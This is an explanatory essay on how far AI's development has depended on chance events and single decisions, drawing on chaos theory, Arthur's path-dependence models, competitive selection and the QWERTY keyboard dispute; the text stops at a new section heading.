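# How much the course of AI development depends on chance events and single decisions

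## What it means for AI's course to depend on chance events

The modern period of artificial intelligence (AI) began around 2012, when neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal values, started to beat older methods at recognising images. About a decade later, companies were selling chatbots that write essays and computer code. People who study this history disagree about how much of it had to happen. Some turning points look accidental, such as the founding of one laboratory or the publication of one paper. AI might be quite different today if one of those events had gone another way, or computing power, money and competition might have produced much the same result anyway.

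Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Using more compute takes more chips or more time, which costs money. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Scaling laws describe how a model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow. Researchers found them by training many models of different sizes. The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Most large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text) use it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

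On one view, AI progress follows compute and incentives. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. It argues that physical constraints and economic incentives lead every society to roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. On the other view, AI's course depended on particular people and choices, such as who founded a laboratory, what it decided to publish and whom investors backed. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to Barnett and colleagues, rejects total technological determinism and argues that people can still advance some technologies ahead of others. Both sides run start-ups. Barnett and colleagues' company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy, which gives them a commercial interest in the conclusion that nobody can stop automation.

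### Comparing two histories

A contingent event is one that could easily have gone otherwise and that the main causes at work did not require. To find out what such an event changed, one would compare two histories that are identical except for that event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) begins with the best-known comparison of this kind, the butterfly effect. A butterfly flaps its wings in Argentina and a tornado strikes Texas three weeks later, while in a copy of that world without the butterfly, there is no tornado. Nobody can run AI's history twice, so all evidence about how it would have gone without a given event is indirect.

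Suppose a fire destroys the only notes on a better way to train models, and their author gives up. The difference between the history with the fire and the one without it can then develop in one of three ways.

The effect of a chance event can fade. Suppose a group discovers a method in one history but misses it in another. In the second history, another group finds the method eight months later and every developer adopts it. After three years, the two histories contain the same models at the same dates. This is called convergence, where histories that differ at first end in the same outcome.

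The delay can also stay constant, so that every later model arrives eight months late, from the same companies and in the same order. Those eight months are the counterfactual delay, which is how much later something would have happened if a given event had not occurred.

A small difference at the start can also grow until the later histories no longer resemble each other, which is called sensitive dependence. For example, during those eight months investors might put their money into a rival approach, and universities might start teaching it. Twenty years later, the two histories could have different leading companies, machines and laws.

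One formula covers all three cases, at least in idealised form. If the gap between two histories starts at *d*, after time *t* it is roughly *d* × e^(λ*t*), where λ is the gap's average growth rate. A negative λ means convergence, a λ of zero means a constant gap, and a positive λ means sensitive dependence.

How much a chance event seems to matter can depend on what one measures. If training compute doubles every year and one possible history runs a year behind another, the slower history always has half as much compute. The absolute gap in compute grows every year, but the delay remains one year. Delays are therefore usually more informative for anything that grows exponentially.

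AI's course depends on a chance event only if two conditions hold, which the philosopher John Beatty distinguishes, as Ereshefsky and Turner (2019) explain in *Historicity and explanation*. The event must be contingent *per se*, meaning that it might not have happened. Later developments must also be contingent *upon* it, meaning that it helped to cause them. A laboratory may exist only because of one lucky dinner conversation and still have changed nothing, because a rival would have done the same work a month later. Cheaper chips changed a great deal, but there was never much doubt that they would come.

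Eric Desjardins, who has worked with Beatty on these questions, puts the second condition in terms of probability. If history has an even chance of reaching event B, and from B an even chance of reaching C, then the chance of reaching C through B is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If something lowers the chance of B to 0.2, the chance of reaching C through B falls to 0.1. So C depends on what happened earlier even though B doesn't guarantee C.

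Some outcomes hardly depend on individual decisions. Kim Sterelny, another philosopher whom Ereshefsky and Turner discuss, describes "robust process explanations" of human history, in which the behaviour of whole populations, within their institutions, leads to a predictable result through a long and complicated series of stages. Barnett and colleagues in effect claim that AI's development has an explanation of this kind.

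AI's course can depend on chance events even if the world is deterministic. Beatty ties contingency to indeterminism, but Ereshefsky and Turner object that this needlessly takes sides in a metaphysical dispute, and they seem right, at least for AI's history. *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (Martin 2013) describes a weaker form of contingency that is enough here. In this form, a stated set of causes cannot account for an outcome, but other causes might account for it completely. For AI, the stated set is usually compute, money and competition. A founder's decision to start a laboratory may have had causes in her own life and still count as contingent, because no data on chip prices would have predicted it.

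### Chaos, path dependence and plain randomness

Sensitive dependence became a sustained field of research through the work of the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who came across it by accident. By the American Physical Society's account, his computer stored the value 0.506127 but printed only 0.506 to save space. Lorenz typed in the shorter number to repeat a weather simulation, wrongly assuming that a difference of one part in a thousand would not matter.

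Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, went on to study the effect in a three-equation model of a heated fluid. Nothing in the model is random, so the same starting numbers always give the same result. Yet two starting points too close to tell apart can lead to considerably different states. To show why, Lorenz used a simplified rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the original number was above one half, subtracts the result from 2. When the rule is applied repeatedly, a small difference *e* between two numbers becomes 2^*k* × *e* after *k* steps, for as long as it stays small. Sequences that start at 0.30 and 0.31 reach 0.40 and 0.08 after five steps.

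When a forecast's error keeps doubling, even much better measurements extend the forecast only a little. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of 0.1 on some scale, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 100. The error has to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, so the forecast fails after about 20 days. If better instruments cut the starting error to 0.01, the error has to grow ten-thousandfold, which takes about 13.3 doublings, or 26.6 days. Making the instruments ten times as accurate therefore adds only 6.6 days, and another tenfold improvement would add only another 6.6.

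Temperatures and wind speeds have limits, so the difference between two forecasts stops growing once they are as far apart as two unrelated days of weather. Lorenz's result did not tell him how quickly errors grow in the real atmosphere, and he allowed that the limit on forecasting might be a few days or a few centuries. For AI, nobody even has equations for the technology's history, or knows how long small differences within it take to double, so the claim that this history is chaotic is an analogy.

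Path dependence is a different pattern, in which a difference grows and then becomes fixed. The outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. The economic historian Puffert explains that this can happen through increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more worth choosing as more people choose it. An early lead, perhaps due to luck, then attracts more users and grows, a process that the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled in the 1980s. It ends in lock-in, where one option is so established that no single user gains by switching. If each new user instead makes an option less attractive to the next, the effect of early luck fades and the process converges on the same result whatever the order of events.

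In practice, chaos and path dependence differ in when small events matter. A small event can change the distant future of a chaotic system at any time, but it affects a path-dependent system mainly before lock-in and hardly at all afterward. A forecaster who waits until a path-dependent system has locked in can therefore predict the result fairly safely. If the transformer is locked in, a rival design that could have won a following in 2017 might fail today even if it were somewhat better.

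In plain randomness, the effect of a chance event neither grows nor freezes in place. If the third of a thousand coin tosses had come up tails instead of heads, the other 999 would be unchanged. The number of heads would fall by one, and the share of heads by a tenth of a percentage point. If AI's history consisted of many small, independent accidents, nobody could predict any one of them, but their total would be quite steady. Better measurement would not help predict the individual accidents, whereas in a chaotic system it extends forecasts at least a little further ahead.

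### Timing, method, leader and rules

Whether AI would have developed the same way has no single answer, because chance may have affected some features of its history and not others. Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about science. Ian Hacking, who named the two sides "contingentism" and "inevitabilism", asked readers to rate from one to five how much contingency they saw in science. Martin thinks this is the wrong sort of question, because the two sides disagree about which features of science could have been different and what those features depended on, and one number cannot express that. His example is the Superconducting Super Collider, a large American particle accelerator that was never finished. With a more generous Congress and a slightly longer Cold War, physicists might have identified the same particle, the Higgs boson, earlier and in the United States rather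 than in Europe.

For AI it helps to keep four outcome levels apart: timing, technical method, leading developer, and rules and norms.

Timing is the date at which AI reaches some level of capability. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, that the compute needed to train a model at the level of GPT-4 became available only around 2020. The laboratory OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in 2023. Barnett and colleagues take the two-year gap between available compute and training as a sign that inventions follow quickly once the means exist. It is some evidence for that, but it doesn't show how long the gap would have been without OpenAI.

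The transformer is the obvious example among methods, though developers might have reached similar results with another design, perhaps using more compute. The example for the leading developer is OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the best-known AI company in the world within weeks, although Google's researchers had published the transformer five years earlier. Rules and norms include laws as well as habits such as publishing or withholding a model. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and nobody could have predicted either decision from trends in computing power.

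Chance events and single decisions probably affect some parts of AI's course more than others. Many developers can buy chips and hire researchers, so if one drops out, another should be able to do similar work after a short delay. A one-month lead barely changes when a capability arrives, but it can determine which developer gets the customers and investment that follow. How much chance affects the choice of method depends largely on how many workable alternatives exist. Rules often come from a few officials acting at a particular moment, and a law can outlast the circumstances that produced it. These expectations are based on the mechanisms involved, and evidence could overturn any of them.

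Lorenz's model shows that convergence and sensitive dependence can occur together in one system. Trajectories that start far apart soon reach the same pair of surfaces, whose shape is stable, but neighbouring trajectories on those surfaces then separate. The region where the system ends up is therefore predictable, while its exact position at a given time is not. Similarly, AI's general level of capability could be predictable even if the particular companies and laws are not. The two also affect each other. For example, a leading developer that keeps its methods secret may slow everyone else down, so a chance event that determines who leads may also affect when capabilities arrive.

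Anyone who claims that AI was inevitable therefore has to specify the level at which it was inevitable and what stays the same in the alternative history. Hacking pointed out that an inevitability claim becomes trivial if too much is held fixed, because the same questions, instruments and assumptions will give the same science. Barnett and colleagues avoid this by making a broad claim about which technologies appear and in what order, and they grant that barriers can cause delay. Someone could accept all this and still think chance determined which company leads the field and what rules it works under.

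## Models of when small events decide which technology wins

Increasing returns to adoption can make the result of early luck permanent, but they don't always. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) worked out when they do, using a model simple enough to solve by hand. He introduces it with an island where many cars arrive at about the same time and drivers have no reason to prefer either side of the road. Some keep left and some keep right until one side gets far enough ahead that everyone else joins it. An event as minor as a dog running into the road could decide which side that is.

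Economists were slow to accept the idea. IIASA, the research institute near Vienna that issued the paper, says publication took six years and 14 rewrites. The 1989 journal version has since been cited more than 13,000 times, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

### A race between two technologies

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters choose one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and they can't delay the choice or switch later. Half are R-types, who prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. Each adoption makes a technology slightly more worthwhile for the next person who chooses it, for instance because its makers have learned from experience.

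Puffert gives the standard payoffs, in which an R-type initially gets 10 from A and 8 from B, while an S-type gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff for both types. An R-type therefore compares 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) with 8 + 0.1 × (adopters of B), and prefers A unless B leads by more than 20. S-types likewise prefer B unless A leads by more than 20. With 80 adopters of A and 59 of B, an S-type gets 16 from A and 15.9 from B, so from then on everyone chooses A.

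Until one technology has that lead, only the order of arrival matters. Call the lead *d*, the number of A's adopters minus the number of B's. Each R-type raises *d* by one and each S-type lowers it by one. To an observer who doesn't know whose machine will wear out next, each arrival is like a coin toss, so *d* follows a random walk. The walk ends when *d* reaches 21 or −21. Mathematicians call these absorbing barriers, because a lead that reaches one can only grow.

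On average this takes 21², or 441, adoptions. From a lead of *d*, the next adopter moves the walk to *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability, and the average of (*d* + 1)² and (*d* − 1)² is *d*² + 1. The squared lead therefore rises by an average of one per adoption until it reaches 441. About 8% of runs are still undecided after 1,000 adoptions.

If a run takes exactly 441 adoptions, the winner ends with 231 adopters and the loser with 210. Their market shares are then about 52% and 48%, so anyone who looked only at the shares would think the contest was close when it was already over.

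Arthur uses "small events" to mean events outside the observer's knowledge, which here are the times when machines wear out. His model doesn't require true randomness, and he accepts that an observer with unlimited knowledge could predict the winner. This is the weaker kind of contingency that Martin describes.

### What changes when returns diminish

Some technologies become less attractive as more people use them. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which costs more once builders have used up the best dam sites. In this version of the model, every ten adoptions of a technology subtract 1 from its payoff instead of adding 1. R-types now switch to B when A leads by more than 20, and S-types switch to A when B leads by more than 20.

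Whenever the lead reaches 21 in either direction, the next adopter, whatever their type, chooses the technology that is behind, so the lead never exceeds 21. After 10,000 adoptions, A's share is therefore between 49.9% and 50.1%, whatever the order of arrival. If adoption has no effect on payoffs, the lead has no limit, but it typically grows only with the square root of the number of adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions it is typically around 100, which puts A's share within about half a percentage point of 50%.

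Arthur identifies four properties of the case with increasing returns. The first is possible inefficiency, meaning that adopters can end up with lower payoffs than the options they passed over would have given them. The second is inflexibility. Once a technology has won, a small subsidy for its rival changes nobody's choice. For example, when A leads by 100, B's supporters need more than 8 extra units to return to B, and the gap widens with each adoption.

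The outcome is also unpredictable, meaning that no forecast of market shares made in advance is sure to converge on the true ones. An observer who knows every payoff can be confident that one technology will take over, and can calculate the odds for each, but can't tell which it will be. Finally, the process is non-ergodic. Under increasing returns, early luck does not average out, so different sequences of small events can produce different winners.

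With diminishing returns, none of the four properties holds. The outcome is efficient, small subsidies still affect future choices, and the forecast and the long-run result are the same for almost every order of arrival.

Nobody in Arthur's model switches technology, so lock-in happens entirely through newcomers' choices. Real users can switch, but switching has drawbacks. In *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), Shalizi separates the money and effort needed to buy and learn a new technology from the disadvantage of leaving a large group of fellow users. That disadvantage exists even when the two technologies are equally good.

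When returns to adoption are constant or diminishing, it is reasonable to explain a technology's success by its merits. When returns are increasing, those merits come partly from adoption, so a technology's superiority today doesn't prove that it was better at the start. If the transformer outperforms rival designs now, that may be partly because engineers have spent years improving it.

### How much luck a small advantage removes

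Chance matters a great deal when R-types and S-types are equally common. Arthur notes that when their numbers are unequal, the random walk drifts toward one barrier, and even a slight drift has a large effect.

If 55% of adopters prefer A, A wins with probability 1/(1 + (0.45/0.55)^21), or about 98.5%. Every sequence of arrivals that ends with B ahead by 21 has a mirror image, with R-types and S-types swapped, that ends with A ahead by 21. The mirror image has 21 more R-types than S-types, and the original has the reverse, so the mirror image is (0.55/0.45)^21, or about 68, times as likely. Since this is true of every win for B, the overall odds in favor of A are also about 68 to 1.

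The same calculation gives these results for other majorities:

| Adopters who prefer A | Chance that A wins | Average adoptions until lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 441 |
| 51% | 70% | 417 |
| 52% | 84% | 360 |
| 55% | 98.5% | 204 |
| 60% | 99.98% | 105 |

A technology also benefits when its supporters prefer it more strongly, even if there are no more of them. Suppose R-types get 12 from A at the start instead of 10, and everything else stays the same. They then choose B only if its lead is more than 40, so the walk ends at 21 or −41. In an even walk, A's chance of winning is the distance from the start to B's barrier divided by the distance between the barriers, which is 41/62, or 66%.

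A modest underlying advantage therefore nearly removes the role of chance, at least with the standard payoffs. Chance matters more when lock-in comes sooner. If each adoption adds 0.4 to the payoff instead of 0.1, a lead of more than 5 is enough for lock-in, and a 55% majority gives A only a 77% chance of winning, because a few early adopters can decide the outcome before the majority's preference shows.

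The result also assumes many separate adopters, each too small to matter much. A single buyer who orders 21 machines on the first day can end the contest. The assumption probably fits AI badly, because a few companies buy very large numbers of chips, and one decision by any of them can equal many steps of the walk.

Feedback doesn't always produce a single winner. The standard example is the Pólya urn, which Arthur and his colleagues Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski generalised in the same year. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls settles towards a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

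Early draws matter far more than later ones. If the first ball is red, red ends up with a majority three times out of four, while the hundredth draw changes red's share by less than one percentage point. Luck also matters less when the urn starts with more balls. An urn that starts with 100 of each colour ends up between 43% and 57% red about 95% of the time.

In the urn model, both colours are equally good. Shalizi quotes a later analysis in which Christian Borgs and colleagues drop that assumption and let newcomers respond to an option's quality, or "fitness", as well as its popularity. They find that first movers keep their advantage, fitter options gain, or innovation is rewarded, depending on how fitness varies across the options. An early lead is secure only under some conditions, even when popularity attracts more popularity.

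### Can foresight and ownership correct a bad start?

A technology can be certain to win and still be worse in the long run. Arthur showed this with a second set of payoffs, in which all adopters are alike. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on, so A wins every time and chance plays no part. After 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 if everyone had chosen it.

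Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that people with money at stake would usually prevent this. Suppose each adopter's payoff depends on how many people eventually join. If everyone knows the payoffs and expects well over 30 adopters, they can see that B will be better and choose it from the start. If the payoff instead depends only on how many people joined earlier, adopters who know the payoffs would rather let others go first. The first adopters then need a reason to choose either technology, and Liebowitz and Margolis think that ownership provides one.

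They illustrate this with two cities competing for firms. A landowner in the city with better long-run prospects can offer the first arrivals cheap leases, or even pay them to come, and recover the money by charging later arrivals higher rents. A patent owner can do the same with a technology.

The payoffs in the second table suggest that such a rescue would take only a small payment. The first adopter of B needs an inducement of 6 to give up A, the second needs 5.7, and the twentieth needs only 0.3. Slightly more than 63 units would therefore bring in all twenty, and the next adopter would find B as good as an A that nobody uses. A's owner can also bid for adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, for about a hundred adopters, A's owner could profitably offer at most 1,450 and B's owner at most 2,090. Those totals seem to count ten groups of ten adopters for A and eleven for B. With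 ten groups for each, B's total is 1,750, which still exceeds A's.

Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns either technology or sets its price, and he says that it doesn't fit patented techniques or trade secrets. It doesn't fit many AI products either, since a company that owns an AI model can sell access below cost to gain users. An early lead among such products is less secure than his model implies if the owner of the better product knows that it is better and has enough money to sell it below cost.

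Liebowitz and Margolis also divide path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when two equally good videotape formats compete and one happens to win.
- Second-degree path dependence means that the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
- Third-degree path dependence means that a better outcome was feasible, and that someone knew or could have found out, yet the worse outcome came about anyway.

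They think that only the third degree conflicts with standard economics and that it requires very restrictive conditions. Someone has to know which technology is better and yet fail to profit from that knowledge, while ordinary adopters know almost nothing beyond their own immediate payoffs.

This argument is about waste, and it doesn't address much of the case that chance matters. If luck decides between two equally good designs, Liebowitz and Margolis would call that first-degree path dependence and see no market failure in it. But the two designs may belong to different companies, whose leaders may make different decisions about safety or secrecy.

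David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objects on similar grounds. David, an economic historian who made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of path dependence, defines a path-dependent process as a random process in which the long-run probabilities of the outcomes depend on the process's own history. Under this definition, a process can lock in to the best available outcome or to a poor one. He says his critics are wrong to link path dependence with chaos, because chaos is a property of deterministic systems. He adds that some path-dependent processes are predictable. Arthur's race with a 55% majority is nearly predictable.

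David objects more specifically to the third degree. If everyone knows that a switch would leave them better off even after all its costs, rational people would presumably make it. A category defined this way will be nearly empty, so finding few examples tells us little about how much history matters. This objection seems fair for third-degree path dependence that persists today. It has less force against past mistakes that people could have avoided, which Liebowitz and Margolis also include.

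The early choice of a technology often creates the costs of switching away from it later. As the year 2000 approached, programmers had to repair the software that organisations were using, although different programs and data formats might have been trivial to fix. Asking only whether a switch is worthwhile today takes such costs as given. David wants economists to ask whether people could have avoided them at the start.

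Puffert accepts that foresight matters but doubts that people have enough of it when a technology is new. The owner of the better technology will subsidise it only if somebody can tell that it is better, and the market may lock in before anyone can. Planning by rival firms doesn't make the result independent of history either, since each firm has incomplete information and limited control. Puffert also notes that the firms care a great deal about who wins, even when society would do equally well either way.

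David finds that the people who made the decisive early choices mostly acted deliberately and for profit, but failed to anticipate what others would build on their work. IBM's engineers, for example, were hurrying to produce a personal computer and gave little thought to how much memory later combinations of programs would need. A decision can thus be explained by its immediate circumstances and still be an accident in relation to the larger system that grows around it.

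Arthur advises a government that clearly favours one technology to support it at the outset, because after lock-in small subsidies achieve nothing and large ones may simply drive out the other technology. David is more cautious, since governments can't foresee the future either. He would rather they delayed any irreversible commitment until people know more about the alternatives.

### Competition that selects the stronger technology

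Adopters in Arthur's model choose whatever suits them and have no reason to harm one another. When firms or states are rivals, however, different histories tend to end with the same technology. A firm that uses a weaker technology loses customers and may close unless it copies its rivals. A state that falls behind risks defeat or poverty, so its leaders have a reason to adopt what stronger states use. The stronger technology can then spread to all the competing firms or states, even if many people would have preferred to live without it.

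One version of this theory, military–economic adaptationism, holds that military and economic competition confines societies and their technologies to a limited set of paths. Barnett and colleagues' argument requires something like this mechanism, because incentives alone don't explain why a society that prefers another path can't stay on it.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, apply similar reasoning to the adoption of technology by states. Most states rely overwhelmingly on foreign technology, so they differ in how intensively they use it. Milner and Solstad argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up adoption, because a state that lags becomes vulnerable to attack or coercion. If they are right, the pressure to converge should rise and fall with competition in the international system.

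Selection also takes time. If firms with the stronger technology start with 1% of a market and grow 10% a year relative to the others, they reach half the market after about 48 years. At 2% a year, they take about 232 years. Imitation can be much faster, but only if rivals can see what makes the leader successful and copy it.

Competition can undo a bad lock-in that no individual adopter could escape, as long as different places lock in to different things. If ten islands each settle independently on technology A or B, with an even chance of either, the probability that all ten settle on A is 1 in 1,024. If B makes an island richer in the long run, it can spread from the islands that chose it once they all begin to trade or fight. A single island has an even chance of settling on A, and it has no neighbour to learn from. AI researchers in many countries read the same papers and use much of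 the same software, so for some purposes their field may be more like one island than ten.

The account that fits best depends a lot on the scale of the question. Over centuries and across many societies, competition has time to remove weak options, so broad categories of technology, such as firearms or electric power, look hard to avoid. A study of one laboratory over three years will find much more room for personal choices, and both findings can be correct. AI's modern period has been short and has involved fairly few leading developers, so the case for convergence through selection is stronger for AI as a general technology than for any particular design or company.

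Competition also selects only for what helps a competitor win now. In Arthur's second table it would favour A, which gives higher returns at the start, unless some competitor was able to wait for B. It does not protect things people value, such as safety or openness, when they bring no advantage over rivals. A rule that slows developers down may thus be hard to keep in one country alone, but it could survive if the main competitors all adopted it.

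### Which option wins and how fast progress goes

These models are mainly about which option wins. In Arthur's model, exactly one adoption takes place at each step, whichever technology is ahead, and payoffs depend on the number of adoptions, not the date. Because the model assumes the pace of adoption, it cannot show whether a small event would have sped it up or slowed it down.

A bad choice can still reduce what users get from a technology, as when A yields 19 and B would have yielded 31. But that loss comes from which of two existing technologies people use, and the model has no process for inventing a third. Arthur suggested a variation in which adoption makes an improvement more likely but not certain, so that the small events would be discoveries, but he left it for further study.

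Competitive selection addresses the question of speed somewhat more directly, since states under pressure may adopt a technology sooner, but it mostly explains how a technology spreads once somebody has it. Estimating how much later AI would have reached a given capability without a particular laboratory or paper requires knowing how soon someone else would have done the same work.

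## Keyboards, railways and reactors: what case histories show

Economists have searched the history of technology for cases of lock-in, and they have argued longest about the typewriter keyboard. Most English-language keyboards still use a layout that Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, and his partners worked out by 1873. It is called QWERTY, after the first six letters of its top row. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that the layout owes its dominance to the order of events in the typewriter industry's early years.

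### How QWERTY became the standard

Sholes's machine had metal arms, called typebars, that swung up to strike the paper from below. When a typist pressed keys in quick succession, the typebars tended to clash and stick. The typist couldn't see the printing point, so after a jam the machine might print the same letter repeatedly before the typist noticed. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys from their original alphabetical order to make clashes rarer. In 1873 the arms maker Remington acquired the manufacturing rights, and its mechanics made most of the remaining changes.

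The typewriter cost $125 and sold badly. According to David, the United States had not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Engineers were finding ways to build typewriters without clashing typebars. The Hammond and Blickensderfer machines had no typebars and first came with an "Ideal" keyboard. The ten letters in its home row, DHIATENSOR, can spell more than 70% of English words.

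David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which was faster than the four-finger hunt-and-peck method it replaced. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and from the start people taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout. An office that bought a QWERTY machine could hire trained typists, and each purchase gave the next student more reason to learn QWERTY. Employers had little incentive to train typists themselves, because a typist could take the skill to another firm. David treats the students' choices as a version of the Pólya urn with stronger feedback, in which one layout's share eventually approaches 100%.

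Typists found it hard to relearn a layout, but manufacturers could change theirs more and more cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for the layout.

### Is QWERTY worse than Dvorak?

David also called QWERTY the wrong system. He compared it with a layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s, citing US Navy experiments in which the Dvorak layout's extra speed supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

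*Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) recounts a difficult search for the Navy's 1944 report, which ended when a Dvorak organisation in Vermont supplied a copy. In the Navy's study, 14 typists practised on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists practised on QWERTY machines and improved by 28%, from a starting speed of 29 words a minute.

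The report doesn't explain how the Navy picked either group, and it gives intelligence and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak typists. The experimenters also compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, but for the QWERTY typists they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. That counted some of the QWERTY group's improvement as part of its starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the group's measured gain almost in half.

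Correcting for this would probably not close the gap. The QWERTY group's 28% gain is about 8 words a minute. Doubling it gives 16, compared with 24 for the Dvorak group. Averaging at the end hid a further gain of unknown size. But if the two groups differed in ability or motivation, correcting the averages could not make the comparison fair. Dvorak was also a naval officer at the time, and Liebowitz and Margolis cite a later researcher, Earle Strong, as saying that Dvorak ran the experiment himself. Dvorak held the patent on the layout, so he had money at stake.

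Strong ran the next major test for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. The agency announced the experiment in January 1956 and decided a few months later to keep QWERTY, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days, or more than 100 hours, to regain their old speeds. August Dvorak had put the figure at 52 hours in the Navy study, according to Bigler's *The Dvorak Keyboard* (2003). The ten then continued training alongside ten equally skilled QWERTY typists, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

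The GSA test used a small sample, with ten typists in each group. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters also accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong. A more basic limitation is that everyone in the test already knew QWERTY. An employer can use the test to decide whether to retrain experienced typists, but it is weak evidence of how fast a beginner could become on either layout.

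Studies of finger movements and typing speed suggest a modest advantage for Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis cite estimates of 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and conclude that Dvorak has no clear advantage. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replies that small margins normally decide competition, so an advantage of a few per cent should help a product beat its rivals unless something prevents it. According to Puffert, the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman puts QWERTY's disadvantage higher, at about 10%.

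Switching from a slightly worse keyboard layout to a better one may not be worth the retraining. Suppose someone types for two hours a day, and 100 hours of retraining would make her 5% faster. She would save almost six minutes a day, so she would need more than 1,000 working days to recover the time she spent retraining. A beginner has to learn some layout anyway, so she would benefit much sooner, but only if she could find machines that used the better one.

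### What Liebowitz and Margolis left unanswered

Dvorak patented his layout decades after QWERTY had become the standard, so tests of it can't explain why QWERTY beat its rivals in the 1890s. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never address David's explanation, which depends on who taught touch typing and which machines they taught it on.

Liebowitz and Margolis concentrate on a popular story in which Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888 on a Remington and so established QWERTY as the better layout. They searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many other contests and demonstrations. In February 1889 the newspaper described one in which Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout. His colleague George McBride typed 129 words a minute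 blindfolded, also on a Caligraph.

These reports disprove the story that one contest decided the outcome. They also show that people could touch-type on other layouts, though not how many schools taught them. Puffert adds that David gave the Cincinnati contest only a modest role, as a demonstration that touch typing worked.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a manufacturer with a better layout could have trained typists and supplied them along with its machines. In the 1880s and 1890s, most offices that bought typewriters had no typists yet, and most future typists had not yet learned to type. Manufacturers were still running placement services for typists in 1923. But as Puffert notes, Liebowitz and Margolis give no evidence that the makers of rival layouts offered such training when QWERTY was taking over. Records of typing lessons from about 1885 to 1895 would do more to settle this than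 another speed test.

### A good design for a temporary problem

Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, asked whether the layout itself was an accident, and found that it was about as good a solution to clashing typebars as its designers could have found with their resources. In the 1873 machine, 44 typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring ones were the most likely to clash, so a letter's place in the circle mattered more than its place on the keyboard. E and R are next to each other on the keyboard, but their typebars were separated by one from the row of numerals above, because typebars from the two rows alternated around the circle.

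He also examined a story that Remington put all the letters of TYPE WRITER in one row so that salesmen could type the name quickly. In a random arrangement, the chance that the name's seven different letters would all land in the top letter row is about 1 in 5,500. That makes pure chance an unlikely explanation, but the keys didn't start in a random order. In 1873, eight letters in the middle row (D, F, G, H, J, K, L and M) were still in alphabetical order. With those eight fixed and the rest shuffled, the chance rises to about 1 in 265.

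In 2011 Kay thought his findings strongly supported David and Arthur, because the layout solved a serious but temporary problem and then outlived it. But in *Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins* (2013), he argued the opposite, that QWERTY suited the early machines so well that its success was no accident. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) extends the argument to foreign relatives such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ, treating each as an efficient response to local needs. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, also describe QWERTY as a product of deliberate design, and say that earlier writers ignored the competitive and patent strategies behind it. The layout's origin is still disputed. Language Log's *QWERTY forever* notes that some people connect it with the telegraph instead of typebar jams.

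Kay's earlier interpretation seems better. Like IBM's engineers with the personal computer, Sholes was solving an immediate problem. He wanted to stop typebars from clashing, and his layout is still used on keyboards without typebars.

Rerunning the tape also gives QWERTY an advantage if every rerun starts with Sholes's machine. This is Hacking's problem of holding too much fixed. If people had first learned to touch-type on Hammond's machine, separating typebars would not have been a reason to prefer QWERTY. Kay's evidence may therefore show that the layout was the natural choice for one machine, while leaving open whether that machine had to set the standard.

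### Stephenson's mine railway

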